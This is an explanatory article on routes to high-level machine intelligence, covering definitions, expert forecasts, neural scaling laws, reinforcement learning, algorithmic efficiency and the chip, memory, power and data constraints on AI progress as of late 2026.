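# Routes to high-level machine intelligence and the pace of AI progress

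## What high-level machine intelligence means, and the routes proposed to it

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do nearly all the work people do, at least as well as people do it. As of December 2026, no machine can do this, though some come close in parts of programming and mathematics. Researchers have proposed several routes to HLMI, from enlarging the neural networks behind today's chatbots to scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer. They also disagree about whether, once a route succeeds, machines would pull far ahead of people within months, over decades, or not at all. Much of both disputes is about words, because people use one name for different machines and treat separate questions about speed as one.

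### How today's systems work

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds them up and passes a result on. Developers find the weights by training the network rather than setting them by hand. They run the network on examples, measure how wrong its output is, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times.

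A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. They usually then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps. Most current agents are language models with access to tools such as a web browser.

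Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says the largest runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Researchers measure what a model can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The testing organisation METR, for example, has a benchmark of software tasks graded by how long they take a human expert. In May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

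### Two definitions under one name

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in a questionnaire of 2012 and 2013, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined it as a machine able to practise "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a definition based on behaviour and a new term that would not associate the questionnaire with any camp, as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" might have done. They later wished they had specified "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. One expert replied that nobody can say what a typical human is.

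Katja Grace and colleagues kept the term but defined it more strictly. In their first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply ...". Grace, Stewart and colleagues used the same wording in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

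These two definitions differ widely. Machines that matched the typical worker in most professions, including accounting, driving and nursing, but cost three times the wage would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI but not that of Grace and colleagues. Even specialists confuse the two definitions, as when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to the results of Grace's survey.

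Three related terms are easily confused with HLMI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and writers often use it for roughly what HLMI means. The Forecasting Research Institute gives its expert panel an unusually exact definition, under which a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and must change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A collection of narrow tools might therefore qualify, but a highly capable model that nobody deployed would not. Superintelligence means a higher level of capability than AGI or HLMI. Bostrom reserves the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every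 domain, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with large organisations of people rather than with individuals.

### What the systems of December 2026 meet

Current systems do well on the difficulty that these definitions require but badly on the breadth. In 2023, respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. An OpenAI system did so three years later, when it proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force, can break down in finite time. Genewein and colleagues also list an AI system that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and a run that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs for them.

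Current systems cannot do "every task." The same respondents expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house after 17 years, and electricians still do that work. Weakness at physical work also keeps current systems short of Müller and Bostrom's definition, though how far short depends on the meaning of "most," which they left vague.

The word "unaided" raises problems even for desk work. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in August that AI writes more than 80% of the code for Anthropic's AI systems, but that developers must check it line by line because the AI too often invents something that does not work. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a program can check proofs.

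The evidence on "more cheaply" is mixed. Some of the most impressive results still take a great deal of computing, but Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given job falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows a higher price, so current systems come nearer to meeting it, but they still fall short of its requirement to cover "every" occupation. A system that settles a question no mathematician could settle has surpassed people at one thing, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires surpassing them at nearly everything. It is harder to judge whether AI is already transformative, because the full effects of a technology show only years later.

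### The routes

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out five routes, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises:

- Artificial intelligence: people build a thinking program, perhaps with ideas borrowed from the brain, perhaps by a brute-force imitation of evolution. A modest "seed AI" might also improve its own design until it is far more capable.
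- Whole brain emulation: people scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model, and run the model.
- Biological cognition: people raise human intelligence itself, for instance by genetic engineering.
- Brain–computer interfaces: people connect brains directly to machines.
- Networks and organisations: people link many minds and tools so well that the whole becomes superintelligent.

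Only the first two routes lead directly to a machine that does human work. Enhancing humans contributes indirectly. Bostrom argued in The Conversation in 2014 that smarter people would bring machine intelligence sooner because they would be better at computer science.

In 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) listed routes to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that involve only machines. It defines HLMI as machines that, singly or together, can perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people perform, or can quickly learn to. The MTAIR model is a quantitative diagram in which each box represents a disputed hypothesis and the arrows show which hypotheses affect others.

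| Route | What builders would do | Hardware needed | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | Vary programs at random and keep the best, over many generations | Enough to rerun the evolution of nervous systems, less whatever engineers can save | An environment that selects for general intelligence |
| Current deep learning | Keep enlarging and refining neural networks | A weighted mix of five estimates, which falls as algorithms improve | Enough data of the right kind |
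| Hybrid statistical-symbolic AI | Join neural networks to hand-designed rules and logic | The deep-learning figure, adjusted up or down | Suitable symbolic methods and data |
| Cognitive-science approach | Copy the way human minds learn | Roughly what a brain computes from birth to adulthood, with an allowance for what evolution built in | A better understanding of human learning |
| Brain emulation or simulation | Model a particular brain, or a generic one | At least what the brain itself computes, and more if fine detail matters | Scanners, neuroscience, a simulated or robotic body, and public acceptance |
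| Neuromorphic AI | Use brain-like parts in a design unlike a brain | As for the cognitive-science approach | Some of the neuroscience that emulation needs |
| Other methods | Something nobody has proposed yet | Unknown | A new idea |

The hardware available to a project in a given year is its budget divided by the price of computation. The team uses five rough estimates of the hardware a route needs, four of them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The estimates are based on the computation that evolution used, the computation of one human childhood, the size of the human genome, the size of a network comparable to the brain, and the trend of benchmark scores as computing grows.

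A route to HLMI gets enough hardware in year *H* and has its other needs met in year *S*. It succeeds in the later of those two years, and HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds.

This is why several routes are better than one. Suppose three independent routes each have a 30% chance of success by some date. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. In practice the routes are not independent. Cheap computing helps all of them, and in MTAIR most of them become easier if small improvements in intelligence are easy to find near the human level. If the three always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be only 30%, so the actual chance is somewhere between 30% and 66%. The team also notes that taking the earliest date can mislead, because the route that comes out first may simply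 be the one whose difficulty the modellers most underestimated. Waiting for the last of several inputs creates an error in the other direction, and the team could not say which error is larger.

MTAIR therefore combines this calculation with cruder ones, such as how often comparably ambitious scientific projects have succeeded. Experts' guesses about routes also have a mixed record. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, cognitive science came first with 48%. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets came fourth, fifth and sixth, and combining those three produced today's systems.

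### Three questions about pace

The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Toby Walsh objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that the largest group came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. Grace and colleagues surveyed a much broader sample. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

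They also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every *task*, better and more cheaply, and the answer was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and the surveyors do not know why they are not. The second group may have answered differently because they had first thought through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. A forecast that moves by about seventy years when the question changes in this way is weak evidence for any particular year.

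The choice of respondents matters about as much. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts when most of their panel would agree that AGI exists. Their median answer was 2050, assuming it happens this century. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who use a different definition, gave on average a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 as of February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a forecasting survey in which half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

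Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public, experts and experienced forecasters all predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders predicted slightly faster progress. This is a reason to be suspicious of the later dates for HLMI, though such short-term forecasts do not directly test any HLMI date.

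Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and forecasts differ on how fast this would happen. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The median respondent to the 2023 survey thought an argument of this kind was about as likely to be right as wrong, but gave only a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. These medians were the same in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Researchers therefore moved their forecasts for HLMI more than a decade earlier without changing their forecasts of what would follow, which is fair evidence that they treat the two as separate questions.

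A jump, or discontinuity, is a sudden advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. It differs from a sustained fast rise. Capability that doubled every month, for example, would rise very fast without a jump. Capability could also leap ahead by twenty years' worth of progress and then return to its ordinary pace. Survey questions about where AI will stand two years after HLMI cannot distinguish between the two.

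Whether progress jumps may depend on the route. In the discussion below *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, one participant singled out brain emulation as an unusual candidate for this because engineers would be copying a finished design instead of working one out piece by piece. An emulation that is nearly good enough might do very little until the last part is in place.

### Two senses of recursive self-improvement

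Much of the dispute about takeoff is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improved system is better at making the next improvement. In the strict sense, a system designs, builds and tests a better successor without people, and the successor does the same. In the loose sense, AI only helps, and people still choose the experiments and check the results. The loose version already exists. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

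The distinction matters because people who are still involved in the process can slow self-improvement down. If a person needs a day to check code, writing it faster does not shorten that day. Yang, a researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel, says AI-written code does not yet amount to genuine recursive self-improvement, and sees verification as the real gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there will be a system able to build its own successor autonomously. Clark had the strict sense in mind, or something close to it.

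Many authors now use the phrase for much less, including models that revise their own answers or train on data they generated. The phrase has also become popular very quickly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) counted 173 preprints with the phrase in the title or abstract up to 17 October 2026, 153 of them from that year.

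## Scaling neural networks, and the chips, power and data it needs

Enlarging neural networks and training them on more data with faster chips has so far made more progress towards HLMI than any other route. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights (also called parameters), trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It had nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was over a hundred times larger. It could translate, do simple sums and answer questions after seeing a few examples in its instructions. People dispute whether such abilities appear suddenly as models grow, but prediction error falls smoothly, so developers can estimate what a larger model will achieve before they pay to train it.

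### The scaling law

The usual form of the estimate comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and in 2022 published a formula for their error. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 2 means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 14%. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β the penalty for finite data. The exponents α and β set how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow.

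*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the formula to the Chinchilla data and gives E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, α = 0.3473 and β = 0.3672. With these values, doubling the number of weights cuts the size penalty by about 21%.

Training takes roughly 6ND floating-point operations: for each token, about two per weight to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A developer with a budget of 6 × 10^23 FLOP can therefore choose any N and D that multiply to 10^23. The refitted constants give these results for three choices:

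| Weights (N) | Tokens (D) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 100 billion | 0.032 | 0.196 | 2.046 |
| 100 billion | 1 trillion | 0.072 | 0.084 | 1.974 |
| 10 billion | 10 trillion | 0.161 | 0.036 | 2.014 |

All three models take the same amount of compute to train. The trillion-weight model is trained on far too little text, and would need about 3.5 times as much, and so 3.5 times the compute, to match the 100-billion-weight model. The ten-billion-weight model has plenty of text but too few weights to make full use of it. The best split for this amount of compute is about 75 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, which made it much too large for its data. OpenAI was following an earlier scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised using most of any extra compute to make models larger.

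Returns diminish steeply. Even if developers always choose the best split, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. The formula also covers only prediction error, so it can't be used to predict which skills a model will gain as its loss falls. Some researchers doubt that any amount of scaling would produce HLMI.

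The first published constants were wrong enough to change the recommended split between weights and text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula and got a data exponent β of 0.366, compared with the 0.285 Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. The other exponent hardly changed. The old exponents implied that a developer with a hundred times the budget should use 8 times the weights and 12 times the text. With the corrected exponents, both should grow about tenfold, as Hoffmann and colleagues had already recommended on other grounds. The formula is still only an approximation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* shows that general-purpose curve-fitting methods describe the same 245 data points better, though they lead to much the same advice on how to split a budget.

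Developers now deliberately train smaller models on far more text than the scaling law calls for. A smaller model costs less each time someone uses it, and these savings can outweigh the cost of the extra training. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times as much text as the law calls for.

### Practice on checkable tasks, and more time to answer

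Until 2024, most gains came from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining in 2022, and that GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 used about 3 × 10^26 two years later. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which drew on two other sources of improvement.

One is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code with tests. The other is extra computation when the model answers. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it replies, and can try several approaches or go back over a mistake. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to use this chain well.

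Reasoning models had a large effect on capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. GPT-5, released in 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model, according to Epoch's *AI software progress*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These systems work as agents for long stretches, but when Epoch tried six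 models on its own staff's work in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch's *Our latest work*.

How far reinforcement learning can go depends on the shape of its own scaling curve. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped one:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

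Here R is the success rate after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that delivers half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. (A and B here are unrelated to those in the Chinchilla law.) If B is 1, nine times C_mid delivers 90% of the possible gain, and further compute can add only the last tenth. Khatri and colleagues predicted the result of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from its early stages and came close. They also found that different training methods have different ceilings, and that a method which looks better with little compute can turn out worse with a lot. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, points out that in their experiments a larger model matched a smaller one after a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

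Most projects may never get near the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) argues that the plateau appears only at budgets beyond most developers' reach, and that before then each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points. Forecasts from this simpler rule were very reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute already used, and less so in coding and planning. That is a short range, because budgets in the field grow fivefold a year.

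In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses OpenAI's published charts to calculate how much its first reasoning models gained from more training. Their success rate on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold from o1's early training to o3. That is about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Ord finds that using 100 times more computation at answering time brought the same gain as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such large increases in training only because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. Ord therefore expects later gains to come mostly from longer reasoning, which costs money every time a model is used.

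Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees that thinking longer is often the cheaper way to improve on a task the model can already sometimes do. But reinforcement learning can also let a model solve tasks that it could not have solved before, however long it thought. Epoch adds that the price of reaching any given level falls quickly, that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o3, and that the data behind Ord's ratio are thin. Those data come from a few charts from one company, so the ratio is a poor guide to the models of 2026. There were still good grounds for predicting a slowdown. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* warned in 2025 that reinforcement learning could not keep growing tenfold every few months, because it would soon take up the whole training budget and then grow only as fast as the budget did. Yet in November 2026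 Epoch still described the rise in the ECI since o1 as a straight line.

### How fast algorithms improve

Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. If a new method needs 10^20 FLOP where the old one needed 10^21, researchers say it has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, falling about 22,000-fold over the period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which still uses the estimate, gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time. Ho and colleagues credited roughly a fifth of the fall, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers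 introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They took a small modern Transformer, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the Transformer itself, made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token after another. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested improvements, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

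They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of loss, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Its advantage grows with the compute budget, so developers with more chips gain more from the same invention. Extrapolated to a typical large budget of 2023, the switch to the Transformer alone reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Adopting Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. Together they give a factor of roughly 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla balance, whose benefits both grow with scale, account for 88% of that gain, again on a logarithmic scale.

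If a company invented nothing and trained the same kind of modern network each year on a growing budget, its efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM on the same budget, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. A high measured rate of algorithmic progress may therefore partly reflect how fast companies bought chips. If so, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, including automated AI research.

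However, the direction of the finding looks more reliable than the number, which depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 budgets were thousands of times larger than the ones tested. Nobody has tuned LSTMs as carefully as Transformers, which may explain some of the gap. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, which the revision halved.

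More recent estimates vary enormously. Patel and Han chose a public training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on every combination. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used a public contest in which entrants train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on fixed data. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at how little compute later developers needed to match an earlier model's scores. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now gives a personal best guess that is well above that study's result and covers all stages of training.

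| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, text and recipes, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach | One small model on fixed text, 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at the budgets of each year, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, early 2026 | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |
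| MIRI | Catching up with an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

The low estimates leave out reinforcement learning and methods that work only at scale, while the high ones include some savings that don't help the leading developer. A company can use far less compute by training a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, and the usual accounting leaves out that compute. So a rate of tenfold or more a year may well describe how fast the compute needed to match last year's best model falls, while the gain to a leader with a fixed stock of chips is probably much smaller. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this interpretation. It attributes frontier progress mainly to a rise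 in compute of close to 5,000-fold, and finds a gain of only 7.5-fold from methods that all developers share. Individual developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach a given level of performance, so those behind have plenty of room to catch up.

### Chips, memory and electricity

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As of mid-2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies training compute by 1.5 each year and higher spending multiplies it by 2.5. Epoch AI's figures show that the length of training runs has also grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Multiplied together, the three factors give 5.25, close to the observed growth rate.

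Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in training compute. A run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers must either buy chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than fivefold a year, with the computing power sold each quarter rising about 2.5 times a year. Since 2023 a dollar has bought 49% more performance each year, in spurts that follow new chip generations. Growth since the early 2010s has been slower on average, with performance per dollar doubling about every two and a half years. Some of the improvement came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, going from 32 bits down to 8 or 4. Epoch AI judges in *What you need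 to know about AI chips* (2026) that little further improvement is left from this method.

An AI chip needs a logic die to do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data, and advanced packaging to join the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the logic dies and does the packaging, and three companies make most of the memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest buyers among chip designers took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Logic factories could therefore have switched more of their output from phones to AI, but there was hardly any memory or packaging left to go with it. In December 2025 an executive at the memory maker Micron called the shortfall the worst in 25 years in the industry.

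Reasoning models and agents make the memory problem worse. To produce one token, chips must move the model's weights from memory into their arithmetic units. For Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, that means about 500 gigabytes, which a rack of 72 Nvidia chips can move in just under a thousandth of a second. The rack serves hundreds of users at once, so each read of the weights produces tokens for all of them. But for every new token it must also read that user's stored conversation, which is no use to the others. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that all the chips of Nvidia's latest generation at the end of 2025 could have produced 20 billion tokens a second for requests 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million for the 128,000-token requests typical of long agent work. Demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while this capacity was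 growing 3.4-fold.

Because of the shortage, the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Suppliers are responding. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 and that customers still asked for more. Newer chips also suit agents better, so capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in the year to November, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

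Electricity is a slower constraint. One chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and by late 2025 all AI data centres together could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, but companies add computing capacity faster than that, so their total power demand keeps rising. Still, developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2022), and Meta expects to have a site more than twice as large by January 2028.

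The first limit on scaling is therefore the supply of chips, specifically of memory and packaging, and the second is money. Companies' spending on AI chips and data centres was heading for $1 trillion a year in 2026. The leading laboratories have so far increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that once they cannot take a larger share, continuing to quadruple their compute each year would require total spending to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

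Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, examined power, chips, data and delays in communication between chips, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used for Grok 4. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute would reach about 3,000 times today's level if the present trend held until 2030. Starting from Grok 4, this would mean 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, over seven times what Sevilla and colleagues thought feasible. So even a fairly optimistic forecast implies that growth in compute would slow before the end of the decade.

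### Running out of text

Data could also become a limit. With the refitted constants, the scaling law implies that 5 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining is best used on about 35 trillion tokens, and 2 × 10^29 FLOP on about 650 trillion. Epoch has estimated the stock of good-quality text at around 300 trillion tokens and expects developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032, according to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki. The 650 trillion figure comes from extrapolating the formula far beyond the models it describes, but it could be considerably too high and still exceed the estimated stock.

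Developers can train on the same text several times, though each repetition teaches less. They can also filter it, as Patel and Han's factor of 12 shows, but filtering shrinks the supply. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. The main hope is synthetic data, which is text written by models to train other models. Laboratories use it widely, but Patel and Han single out how far it can extend a dataset as an open question. Distillation, which trains one model to copy another, cannot answer that question because the copy does not advance the frontier beyond the original model.

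Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem, because the model generates its own attempts and a checker marks them. Laboratories then run short of good tasks with reliable checks, and they spend billions of dollars building them. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and programming and less well for jobs in which nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow AI progress but not stop it. Among other data limits, it examines the common objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which would take years or decades to collect.

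### AI-designed chips and unusual ones

AI already helps to design chips. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described a reinforcement-learning system that arranges the blocks of a chip on its surface, a job that takes engineers weeks. Google has used it on several generations of its own AI chips. But when Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested a reconstruction of the system in 2023, older methods often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the test had left out the system's pre-training on earlier chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to select among them. In 2025 it proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming chip.

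These improvements each affect a single step of a long process. Better design can raise the work done per chip, and so get more out of scarce memory, but it does not add memory factories or shorten the roughly sixteen weeks between making a logic die and shipping the finished chip.

Neuromorphic chips borrow features of the brain, such as keeping memory next to the circuits that do arithmetic. In principle, this eases the bottleneck that agents run into. IBM's NorthPole, announced in 2023, recognised 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a graphics chip made with a comparable process. In 2024, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards at less than a thousandth of a second per token. However, each chip holds only about 200 megabytes, so a model the size of Kimi K2.6 would need more than two thousand of them. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024,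 simulates 1.15 billion simple neurons using at most 2,600 watts.

The Californian company Cerebras takes a less radical approach. It makes a single giant chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, and sells it for running models that need to answer quickly. The leading laboratories still mostly use conventional chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Small models can run on brain-like hardware using very little energy, but this hardware has not yet contributed to the growth in training compute.

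### Is there a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power so large that a new algorithm could run at great scale as soon as somebody found it. In the argument for a sudden takeoff, computing power keeps growing while the key algorithm for HLMI is missing. When the algorithm arrives, it needs only a small part of the available hardware, so its owner can run millions of copies, or much faster ones, within days. A later arrival would mean a bigger jump, because computing power would have had longer to grow.

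The argument made most sense when most of the world's computers had nothing to do with AI and no laboratory spent much on compute. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares the recent boom to the rise of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because its ingredients were already in place. The spare computing capacity has since given way to a shortage, and AI companies now buy chips as fast as factories can make them. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for an entire data centre and part of another, a price it would be unlikely to pay if there were idle chips elsewhere.

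But chips already in use can be reassigned. At the end of 2025 the five best-equipped laboratories used less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI alone used 10–15%. The compute outside those five laboratories ran recommendation feeds, image generators, smaller companies' models and the like. A laboratory of OpenAI's size that found a decisive algorithm could in theory multiply its compute seven- to tenfold by taking over every AI chip in operation. It would have to outbid or persuade the current users, and the xAI deal suggests that even a direct competitor will sell if the price is high enough.

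The number of copies would also be very large. If a model the size of Kimi K2.6 were enough for HLMI, the world's stock of the latest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could have run about 14 million copies on long agent tasks, or over 500 million on short ones. Each copy would produce 35 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. Those chips made up only about two fifths of the world's AI computing power. So the overhang argument is right that a great deal of hardware would already exist, even though all of it is in use.

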